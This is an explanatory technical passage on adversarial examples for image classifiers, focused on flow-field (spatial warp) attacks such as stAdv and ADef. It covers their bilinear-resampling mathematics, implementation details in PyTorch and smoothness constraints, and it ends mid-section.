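# Adversarial images made by moving pixels along a smooth flow field

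## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and pixel-value distance

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "ostrich" or "car", to a picture. Researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to a picture, calculated from the classifier itself, can make the label wrong while the picture looks the same to a person. Most work on the subject concerns changes to pixel values, which make pixels slightly brighter or darker. Flow attacks instead move the existing colours. The attacker shifts each part of the picture a small distance along a smooth pattern, much as a print on a rubber sheet moves when someone pulls the sheet. This pattern is called a flow field, and it gives each output pixel a two-number displacement that specifies where in the original image to take its value from. Flow attacks use mostly the same methods as the older attacks on pixel values, and most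 of the defences they face were built against those attacks, so this section describes the older attacks first.

### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A classifier's input is a list of numbers, with *hw* numbers for a greyscale image of *h* by *w* pixels and three times as many for a colour image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the usual convention of scaling each number to between 0 and 1. Image files commonly store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, and that is why many quantities in the field are fractions of 255.

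A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers to compute one score for each class, called a logit and written $Z(x)_i$ for image $x$ and class $i$. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the network's label is the class with the largest logit.

During training, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the network is on an image $x$. It is a single number that grows as the network, with weights $\theta$, gives less probability to the correct label $y$. The computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the image instead. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at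 which the loss would rise if that value rose. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, also computes this one with little computation.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used such gradients to search for the smallest change that would give an image a label they chose. They found a hard-to-see change for every image they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label.

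*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Moving each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the output by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. Random noise has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel out.

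An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge but can often build a stand-in network, attack it, and submit the resulting images to the real target. Such transferred attacks work because networks share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their images also fooled networks with different numbers of layers, and even networks trained on a separate half of the data.

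### Norms and the usual bounds

"Slightly altered" needs a definition before anyone can compare attacks. The standard one takes the difference $\delta$ between the altered and original pixel values and measures its size with an Lp norm:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. The images within a fixed distance of the original form an Lp ball around it. An additive attack adds a bounded number to each pixel value, which keeps the result inside such a ball.

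Three collections of labelled images recur throughout the literature, each with its customary L-infinity bounds.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Usual L-infinity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | up to 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 8/255 (about 0.03) |
| ImageNet | larger colour photographs, often cropped to 224 × 224 or 299 × 299 pixels | 1,000 | 2/255 to 4/255 (about 0.01 to 0.02) |

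"ImageNet" here means the common 1,000-class version, which has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the common range of perturbation sizes on MNIST and 2/255 as the common choice on ImageNet. The public RobustBench leaderboard uses 4/255 on ImageNet (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020).

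The MNIST bound can be much larger than the others because each pixel in that dataset is close to either "ink" or "no ink", and people can read a digit through a good deal of grey. Researchers generally pick bounds small enough that the true label should stay the same for every image in the ball.

### FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their linear argument into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

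$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ this single step made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

Real networks are only roughly linear, so one long step tends to miss the point of highest loss in the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. After each step it returns the image to the allowed set, which for an L-infinity ball means clipping any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each of five images per dataset, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From these results they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients and stays inside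 the ball is unlikely to do much better than PGD.

Carlini and Wagner set the problem up the other way round. Their attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $t$ is the target class. The second term measures how far the target's logit trails its strongest rival. With $\kappa = 0$ it vanishes as soon as the target draws level, leaving the optimiser free to shrink the change, while a larger $\kappa$ demands a more confident mistake. A search over $c$ finds the right balance between the terms, and a change of variables keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The attack made its name on defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image. The defence had stopped particular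 algorithms from finding adversarial examples, and the examples were there all along.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted is adversarial training: training a network on attacked images that are generated anew as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and brought the error of a similar MNIST network on FGSM images down from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with large bounds learned to handle that one step and had no resistance to PGD. They put PGD inside the training loop instead and stated the aim as a problem with two players,

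$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

in which the attacker picks the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$, and the trainer picks weights that keep even that loss low, on average over the data.

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 89.3% on MNIST at a bound of 0.3 and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both against white-box PGD. Attacks computed on another network and transferred to theirs were less effective. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven-step PGD computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when the attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on ordinary images.

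Robust accuracy has improved steadily since then, but at the expense of accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares every adversarially trained network in the RobustBench catalogue with ordinary ones. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, the 30 listed networks average 46.69% robust accuracy and 73.12% clean accuracy. The robust accuracies are measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Like any score obtained by attacking, they are upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them.

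A second limit, which matters more for flow attacks, is that adversarial training covers only images in the set $S$. Mądry and colleagues wrote that $S$ should capture perceptual similarity, but they used an L-infinity ball and left richer notions of similarity to later research. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient. Experiments are needed to show how well a network trained inside an Lp ball (an Lp-trained network) resists other changes.

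### Why pixel-value distance is a poor stand-in for similarity

Under both the L-infinity and L2 norms, an image can be closer to a blank grey square than to a copy of itself shifted by one pixel. For example, a 28-by-28 image might consist of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Shifting it one pixel to the right, with the pattern continuing at the edge, keeps the same set of stripes but turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L-infinity distance from the original is then 1 and the L2 distance is $\sqrt{784} = 28$, both the largest possible for an image of that size. Replacing the original with a flat mid-grey removes the stripes but changes each pixel by only 0.5, so the distances are 0.5 and 14.

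One-pixel stripes are the extreme case, but the norms are still poor measures of visual similarity when the stripes are wider. With stripes four pixels wide, only one column in four changes, so the L2 distance of the shifted image falls to 14, the same as for the grey square. The L-infinity distance stays at 1. Shifting a photograph has a smaller effect because its smooth regions hardly change, but any sharp edge between dark and light still produces a large difference.

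People mostly overlook such shifts. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 participants pairs of 256-by-256 photographs side by side and asked whether the two were the same. Participants answered yes for 93.3% of identical pairs, 80.7% of pairs one pixel apart and 56.0% of pairs two pixels apart. Even quite small shifts are therefore not reliably invisible, at least to viewers who know that a shift may be present. Classifiers can be more sensitive. Ghildyal and Liu cite an earlier experiment by Azulay and Weiss in which moving the image by one pixel changed a classifier's top prediction for 30% of 1,000 validation images, with no attacker involved.

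An image can also change a lot visually while its distance under these norms stays small. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) gives the example of blurring, which greatly changes how a picture looks but changes its L2 distance little, because the norm treats each pixel as independent of its neighbours. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds the case of erasing a few important edges or corners. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural study that no choice of *p* fits human perception. It also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had.

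The Lp ball is still useful. Anyone can check whether an image lies inside it, and at the usual bounds nearly every image inside looks like the original, which is what a defender needs for a fair test. Carlini and Wagner conceded in 2016 that no distance matches human judgement perfectly, but they used the norms anyway. The more serious error for security, as the stripes show, is that a great many images that look like the original lie far outside the ball, where an attacker is free to search.

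### Appearance and geometry

In computer graphics, two things determine how an object looks in a picture. Light and material set how bright each point is, while geometry, which pixel-value distance does not account for, sets where each point lands. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) takes this distinction from Richard Szeliski's 2010 work and observes that most earlier attacks had altered light and material while keeping geometry fixed.

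Attacking an image's geometry with the same tools requires a gradient with respect to position, which measures how the loss would change if a pixel took its value from slightly further left. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) had already provided one so that classifiers could learn to crop, rotate or straighten their own input. Its module computes a source location in the input for each output pixel and reads the value there, as graphics software does when it wraps a texture around a surface.

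Source locations usually fall between pixels, and whether the method works depends on how the module estimates the values there. If it copies the nearest pixel, the value stays constant as the location moves slightly and then jumps, so the gradient with respect to the location is zero almost everywhere. Jaderberg and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. This average changes continuously with the location, so the gradient of the loss can pass back through the pixel values to the source coordinates.

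Two 2018 papers describe attacks that fool a classifier by resampling the image with a separate displacement for each pixel, whereas a rotation or translation sets all the displacements with a few numbers. Xiao and colleagues' attack, stAdv, searches for a flow field that minimises a classification loss plus a penalty on differences between neighbouring displacements. ADef, by Alaifari and colleagues, builds its deformation from repeated small steps, each computed from a linear approximation of the classifier.

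## How a flow field produces the altered image

stAdv and ADef find their flow fields in different ways, but both apply the field to the image with the same operation, a warp. Adding an output pixel's displacement to its own position gives the lookup point, where the program reads the original's value.

Xiao and colleagues write the displacement of pixel $i$ as $(\Delta u_i, \Delta v_i)$. If the pixel sits in column $u_i$ and row $v_i$, the lookup point is

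$$(u, v) = (u_i + \Delta u_i,\; v_i + \Delta v_i).$$

The displacement points from the output back to the original, so the picture moves the opposite way. If every output pixel takes its value from the original pixel one place to its right, the whole picture shifts one place to the left.

### Why the lookup runs backwards

Pushing each original pixel forward to a new place would leave holes in the output, as Mucsányi and colleagues note. If the left half of a picture moves one column to the left while the right half stays put, no pixel lands in the column between them. If the left half moves to the right instead, two pixels land in the same place, and the program needs a rule for choosing between them. Fractional displacements are also a problem, because a pixel that moves by 0.3 lands between two grid positions.

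The backward lookup gives every output pixel exactly one value, whatever the field looks like. Where the forward version left a hole, the backward version repeats a column of the original, and where two pixels collided, it drops a column. The viewer sees a slight stretch in the first case and a slight squeeze in the second.

### The average of four pixels

The value at the lookup point is the bilinear average of the four pixels around it:

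$$x'_i = \sum_{q \in N(u,v)} x_q \,\big(1 - |u - u_q|\big)\big(1 - |v - v_q|\big).$$

Here $N(u,v)$ is the set of those four pixels, $x_q$ is the value of pixel $q$ in the original image, and $(u_q, v_q)$ is its position. A pixel's weight grows as the lookup point gets closer to it, and the four weights always add up to 1. For a displacement of 0.3 to the right and 0.2 down, the weights are 0.56 for the pixel itself, 0.24 for its right neighbour, 0.14 for the one below and 0.06 for the one diagonally below. Later attacks such as *SSTA* (2023) and *STBA* (2024) use the same warp.

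In a colour image, all three channels share the same displacement. Jaderberg and colleagues designed their sampler this way to keep the channels aligned. This also restricts the attacker, who has only two numbers per pixel, the horizontal and vertical displacement, to control three colour values. An additive attack can raise a pixel's red value and lower its blue value independently, but a flow attack can produce only mixtures of colours already present nearby in the image. In greyscale, the two numbers control a single value, so different flow fields can produce exactly the same image.

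### An edge and a flat region

Suppose a row of six greyscale pixels has a sharp edge in the middle, and a flow field displaces every pixel by 0.3 pixel, first to the right and then to the left.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup 0.3 to the right | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup 0.3 to the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

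Pixel 3, the last black pixel, takes its new value from a point 0.3 of a pixel to its right. That value is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, a change of about 77 of the 255 levels in an ordinary image file and more than nine times the usual additive bound on CIFAR-10. Pixels 1 and 2 have the same displacement but do not change, because their new values are averages of black pixels only.

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, put the formula into a form that makes the reason plain. Write $x_{00}$ for the pixel's own value, $x_{10}$ for its horizontal neighbour on the side of the lookup, $x_{01}$ for the vertical one and $x_{11}$ for the diagonal one. For a horizontal displacement $a$ and a vertical displacement $b$, each between 0 and 1, their Lemma 1 gives

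$$x' = x_{00} + a(1-b)(x_{10} - x_{00}) + b(1-a)(x_{01} - x_{00}) + ab\,(x_{11} - x_{00}).$$

Every term after the first contains a difference between the pixel and one of its neighbours. With $a = 0.3$, $b = 0$ and a difference of 1, the change is 0.3, as in the table. When all the differences are zero, displacement within the cell has no effect. The largest change comes at corners. For example, a black pixel whose three neighbours in the cell are all white changes by 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.51 when its new value is sampled 0.3 pixel away both horizontally and vertically.

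Two further lemmas compare this with additive noise. Suppose an additive attacker may change each value by $\delta$ and a flow attacker may displace each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ horizontally and vertically, with $\varepsilon$ at most 1. The flow attacker can make the larger change wherever some horizontal or vertical neighbour differs from the pixel by more than $\delta/\varepsilon$. The additive attacker can make the larger change wherever all eight neighbours differ from it by less than $\delta/2\varepsilon$. For $\delta = 8/255$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, these thresholds are about 27 and 13 levels, so quite faint texture is enough for the flow attacker to make the larger change. Jordan and colleagues checked 384 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and found high-contrast and low-contrast pixels in every one, so neither attack can reproduce everything the other can.

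### Displacement times image gradient

Collecting the terms of the identity differently gives

$$x' = x_{00} + a(x_{10} - x_{00}) + b(x_{01} - x_{00}) + ab\,(x_{11} - x_{10} - x_{01} + x_{00}).$$

The last term carries the factor $ab$, which is 0.09 when both displacements are 0.3 and 0.01 when both are 0.1. Dropping it leaves the first-order form,

$$x'_i \approx x_i + (\Delta u_i, \Delta v_i) \cdot \nabla x_i,$$

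or new value = old value + displacement times image gradient. The image gradient $\nabla x_i$ is the rate at which brightness changes from one pixel to the next, horizontally and vertically. It belongs to the picture alone and has nothing to do with the classifier.

To first order, the change in a pixel's value is the dot product of the image gradient and the displacement, so only the part of the displacement that runs across an edge has any effect. Sliding along a straight edge replaces black with black and white with white. The approximation breaks down once the lookup point moves past the neighbouring pixel. On black and white stripes one pixel wide, a displacement of two pixels across the stripes returns the original value, but the approximation predicts a change of twice the full range from black to white. ADef uses this approximation and recomputes it after each step because it holds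 only for short displacements. It needs about four to seven steps on average.

Both attacks produce larger displacements near edges, as the formula predicts. Alaifari and colleagues derive this for ADef, provided the classifier's own gradient is moderate. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in fields they optimised by another method. In their photograph of a mountain bike and other objects, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike.

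### The values a pixel can reach

The four weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the new value lies between the smallest and the largest of the four values averaged. The output is a valid image without clipping. Alaifari and colleagues modelled ADef on DeepFool, an additive attack whose perturbations can push pixel values out of range, and they count avoiding this problem as an advantage of ADef.

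A flow field limits the values an attacker can give each pixel. In a greyscale image, if a pixel's new value is sampled from a point up to one pixel away in each direction, it can only fall between the darkest and lightest values in the surrounding 3-by-3 block, so a pixel that is already the lightest of the nine can't be made lighter. An additive attack doesn't have this restriction, and could put a faint grey speck in the middle of a white wall.

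Each new pixel value is guaranteed to stay within the range of its neighbours only if the resampling is bilinear and the whole image is warped. The documentation for *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, the resampling function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, warns that bicubic resampling may overshoot, producing negative values or values above 255, and advises clamping the result. *STBA* warps only the high-frequency part of the image, which holds the fine detail, and then adds back the unwarped low-frequency part. The sum can fall outside the neighbours' range even though each warped value stays within it.

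### From the classifier's loss to the displacements

To search for a good field, the attacker needs to know how the loss would change if a displacement changed slightly. In stadv, an open-source implementation of Xiao and colleagues' attack, the warp is an extra layer between the image and the first layer of the trained network. Backpropagation then runs through the network as usual and continues one layer further, to the flow field. For the horizontal displacement of pixel $i$, the chain rule gives

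$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta u_i} = \sum_{c} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{i,c}} \cdot \frac{\partial x'_{i,c}}{\partial \Delta u_i},$$

where $c$ runs over the colour channels. The first factor is the gradient with respect to the pixel's value, which FGSM and PGD also use. The second follows from Lemma 1. For a displacement to the right, it is

$$\frac{\partial x'}{\partial a} = (1-b)(x_{10} - x_{00}) + b\,(x_{11} - x_{01}),$$

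an average of the horizontal differences in the upper and lower rows of the cell. There is no sum over other pixels, because each displacement affects only its own output pixel.

Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit of brightness added to pixel 3 in the table. The contrast to its right is 1, so the loss rises by 2 per pixel of displacement, and a displacement of 0.3 adds about 0.6. If the classifier were just as sensitive to pixel 2, the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel's displacement would still be zero, because the brightness doesn't vary there. A displacement therefore helps the attacker only where the classifier is sensitive and the picture varies.

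Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*, use the chain rule to show that the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the flow is at most a constant $C$ times the norm of the gradient with respect to the pixels, where $C$ is the largest norm the warp's derivative can take. They also expand the loss around the zero flow. To first order, the change in loss is the sum over all pixels of gradient times displacement, so many tiny displacements can add up to a large effect, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument about pixel values.

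These gradients have a very short range. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* that they depend only on differences between adjacent pixels, so an edge two pixels from the lookup point contributes nothing. They instead take extra samples at random points nearby, eight in their experiments, and fit a linear slope to them. They wanted this mainly for networks that shrink an image while transforming it, where adjacent pixels give little information about the overall change. A flow attack keeps the image at its original size and moves pixels only slightly, so the short range should do less harm. The gradient of the classification loss alone still cannot move a pixel in a flat area towards a more distant edge, but a penalty that ties neighbouring displacements together can.

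### The kink at whole-pixel positions

The bilinear average is continuous, but its slope jumps whenever the lookup point crosses a pixel's position. For pixel 3 in the table, the slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, towards the white pixel, so there is no single derivative at the position itself. Jaderberg and colleagues use sub-gradients at these points, which in practice means picking a slope by a fixed rule.

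The breaks matter because the zero flow, the natural starting point for the search, puts every pixel on one. The stadv source code rounds the lookup position down to find the first column and adds one to find the second. With zero flow, it therefore compares each pixel with its right-hand neighbour, except in the last column, and it treats rows in the same way. At the start, pixel 3 has a slope of 1, and pixel 4 has a slope of 0 because pixel 5 is as white as pixel 4. Looking 0.3 pixel to the left would darken pixel 4 by 0.3, as much as looking the same distance to the right would brighten pixel 3. The first gradient omits this darkening, which is half of what the attacker could do at this edge.

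The first gradient can also point the wrong way. If a white line one pixel wide runs across a black background, the slope to the right of the line is −1, so an attacker trying to brighten a white pixel would move its lookup point to the left, where the value falls just as fast. No displacement can brighten that pixel, because it is already the lightest in the block. Starting from small random displacements takes the search off the kinks, but each pixel then has the slope of whichever side it landed on. Neither problem stops the attack from working, because later steps compute new slopes at fractional positions and an ordinary image has plenty of edges facing each way.

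### Blur from fractional displacements

Averaging neighbouring pixels blurs the image. If every pixel is sampled from half a pixel to its right, it takes the mean of two adjacent pixels, and stripes one pixel wide become a uniform grey. A displacement of 0.3 pixels changes the stripes' values from 0 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.7, which cuts the contrast from 1 to 0.4. Whole-pixel displacements cause no blur because all the weight falls on one pixel. Coarser detail survives much better. The sharp edge in the table, for example, gains a single grey pixel.

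Warping an image averages neighboring pixel values, so a flow attack changes sharpness as well as geometry, and some of its effect on a classifier may come from the blur. Warping the result again averages the values again, so blur could accumulate in ADef, which builds its deformation in steps. Alaifari and colleagues note that, if there are only a few steps, one can add up their fields and warp the original once.

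### Image borders

Near the border, a lookup point can fall outside the image, and methods handle this differently. The stadv code moves the point back to the nearest border position, which repeats the outermost pixels. Alaifari and colleagues consider only fields that keep every lookup point inside the image. PyTorch can treat everything outside as zero, repeat the border values, or reflect the image at its edge.

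Zero padding is PyTorch's default, and it weakens the limit on which values a pixel can take. If a photograph has a bright sky along its top edge, a pixel whose value is sampled from slightly beyond that edge will have some black mixed in, even though the sky there contains none. An attack with this setting can therefore darken the border in a way that rearranging the picture's own pixels could not. The other two settings keep every new value within the range of the original's pixels.

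### Pixels or coordinates from −1 to 1

Programs use one of two units for displacements. stadv uses pixels, while PyTorch follows Jaderberg and colleagues in using coordinates that run from −1 at one side of the image to 1 at the other, whatever the image's size. PyTorch also takes the lookup position rather than the displacement, so the attacker has to add the flow to a grid of the pixels' own positions. The vertical displacement comes first in stadv, but the horizontal coordinate comes first in PyTorch.

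In PyTorch's default setting, −1 and 1 mark the outer edges of the border pixels, so in an image $W$ pixels wide, each pixel spans $2/W$ units. A displacement of 0.01 is then 0.16 pixel on a CIFAR-10 image and about 1.5 pixels on an ImageNet image 299 pixels wide. In the alternative setting, −1 and 1 mark the centres of the border pixels, and a pixel spans $2/(W-1)$ units. This difference in scale is small, but mixing the two settings causes a larger error. According to torchsample's *About Align Corners*, the position (−1, −1) in the default setting is the outer corner of the top-left pixel, where the average includes zeros from beyond the border. If the attacker builds the grid for one setting and samples with the other, even the zero flow stretches or squeezes the picture, and lookups at the borders are half a pixel off. PyTorch changed its default after version 1.2.0, so old attack code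 may distort images this way on a newer version without any error message.

Published flow sizes are hard to compare because displacement can be measured in pixels or in coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image, and papers don't always state which they use. Jordan and colleagues limit displacements on CIFAR-10 to 1.6 pixels, or 0.1 in coordinates. Xiao and colleagues give root-mean-square displacements of 0.0518 on MNIST and 0.000211 on ImageNet-style images, with no unit. If the ImageNet figure is in pixels, a displacement of that size would change even a black-white edge by only about a twentieth of one grey level, which rounding to 8 bits would erase. If it is in coordinates, the displacement is about 0.03 pixel and would change such an edge by about 8 levels. The coordinate reading is more plausible, but the pixel reading remains possible because an average over a whole photograph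 could hide a few much larger displacements among many near zero.

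## Keeping the flow smooth

A flow field can scramble a picture even if every displacement in it is small. Suppose an attacker can choose, for each pixel beside a straight vertical edge between black and white, whether to take the value one pixel to the left or one pixel to the right. Some black pixels can then turn white and some white ones black, which makes the edge ragged. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, observe that moving every pixel independently by up to one pixel can give a very pixelated image, which people easily recognise as unnatural beside the original.

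The usual measure of a field's size is its maximum displacement, the length in pixels of the longest displacement. Alaifari and colleagues write it as

$$\|\tau\|_T = \max_i \sqrt{\Delta u_i^2 + \Delta v_i^2}.$$

This number doesn't depend on how neighbouring pixels move relative to each other, so attackers need a further constraint. They can penalise differences between neighbours, filter the field, set a hard limit on the differences, or build the whole field from a few numbers.

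### The total variation penalty

For every pixel $p$ and each pixel $q$ directly next to it, the penalty in stAdv's loss adds the length of the difference between their displacements:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}.$$

Xiao and colleagues took the idea from total variation, which Rudin, Osher and Fatemi used in 1992 to remove noise from images. A three-by-three pixel grid is enough to show how it behaves. The three fields below have only horizontal displacements, none longer than 0.1 pixel.

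| Field | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
| Gentle stretch | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 1.2 |
| Random jitter | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 3.2 |

The grid has twelve pairs of neighbours, and the sum counts each pair twice. In the stretch, the six horizontal pairs differ by 0.1 each, which gives 1.2. In the jitter, eight pairs differ by 0.2 each, which gives 3.2. The gap is wider for larger images, because a stretch spreads the same total change over more pixels. On a 32-by-32 image with the same largest displacement, the sum is 12.8 for the stretch and about 397 for a random jitter.

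The penalty limits the differences between displacements but not the size of the displacements themselves. It is zero for any uniform shift, whether the shift is a tenth of a pixel or ten pixels long.

The smoothness formula also allows tears, where the flow changes abruptly between neighboring pixels. Because it adds up plain lengths, the penalty is the same whether the flow changes by one pixel in a single jump along a row or in ten steps of 0.1. If the formula squared each difference, the penalty for the jump would be ten times that for the gradual change. A tear is invisible in a clear sky but splits a window frame that it crosses.

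Because the smoothness penalty is only one term in a sum, the attacker can accept a rougher flow wherever this lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the weighted penalty. The resulting attack is strong, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular pair of neighboring pixels will move similarly. The approach is still in use. *ARMOR* (2026) combines several attacks, including a flow attack with a smoothness term of this kind.

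Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, examined images produced by such attacks and found that the flow tends to shuffle pixels within small regions, whatever the weight on the penalty. They give two reasons: small moves where colours change sharply are already enough to fool the classifier, and the optimisation does not take the shape of objects into account.

Xiao and colleagues' evidence is visual, but their measurements allow a rough check. They report an average for the differences between neighbouring pixels' displacements and another for the displacements. Dividing the first by the second gives a measure of roughness that doesn't depend on the unit of displacement. If each pixel has four neighbours, independent displacements would give a ratio of about 2.8. A square block $k$ pixels wide, moving as one piece against a still background, would give $\sqrt{8/k}$.

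The ratio is about 1.35 on ImageNet-style photographs, corresponding to blocks only four or five pixels wide. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.80, or blocks of twelve or thirteen pixels. On MNIST it is 0.16, so low that neighbouring pixels must move almost together over most of the image. These figures are approximate because they are ratios of averages over many images. By these ratios, Sun and colleagues' description fits large photographs well and digits poorly.

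### Gaussian filtering

ADef smooths the field directly with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each displacement with a weighted average of those around it. The weights follow a bell curve of standard deviation $\sigma$. Filtering a finished field would normally weaken the attack, because displacements in opposite directions partly cancel, so ADef compensates by rescaling the field.

Let $f$ be the wrong label's logit minus the correct label's, which is negative until the attack succeeds, and let $G$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to the displacements. To first order, a field $\tau$ closes the gap if the dot product $G \cdot \tau$, summed over all pixels, equals $-f$. Writing $S$ for the filter, ADef uses

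$$\tau = \frac{-f}{\|SG\|^2}\, S(SG).$$

The filter $S$ is symmetric, so $G \cdot S(SG) = SG \cdot SG = \|SG\|^2$. This cancels the denominator and leaves $-f$, as required. The smoothed field therefore produces the same predicted change as an unsmoothed one, but with longer displacements. Where the gradients of neighbouring pixels point in different directions, averaging cancels much of them, so the rescaling lengthens what remains.

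Alaifari and colleagues measured this drawback on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by attacking the validation images it classified correctly. The last two columns are averages over the successful attacks.

| Filter width $\sigma$ (pixels) | Attack success rate | Maximum displacement (pixels) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 99.12% | 0.53 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 | 4.0 |
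| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 | 5.5 |

A little smoothing barely lowers the attack's success rate, which falls by less than a fifth of a percentage point with $\sigma = 1$, the setting Alaifari and colleagues used for their main ImageNet experiments. Wide filters lower it much more, though the table probably overstates how much. An attack counted as successful only if the label was wrong and the maximum displacement was at most 3 pixels. They concede that this limit may be rather conservative for very smooth fields, which can move large parts of a picture further without visible damage. One of their examples, a recreational vehicle deformed with $\sigma = 8$, counts as a failure because it exceeds the limit.

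The Elastic attack in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) modifies stAdv for larger images. It optimises a raw field whose horizontal and vertical displacements may not exceed $\varepsilon$, then smooths the field with a Gaussian filter, using $\sigma \approx 3$ for images of 224 by 224 pixels. The filter's weights are positive and add up to 1, so the smoothed displacements stay within the same cap. After smoothing, the horizontal or vertical displacements of two neighbouring pixels can differ by at most about $0.27\varepsilon$. They differ by that much only if the raw field jumps from one extreme to the other between them. Since $\varepsilon$ limits both size and roughness, the attacker can use PGD without a separate penalty.

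### Hard limits on neighbours

Ruoss and colleagues state the two requirements separately. No displacement may be larger than $\delta$, and no two neighbouring displacements may differ by more than $\gamma$ in either coordinate:

$$\max\big(|\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q|,\; |\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q|\big) \le \gamma \quad \text{for all neighbours } p, q.$$

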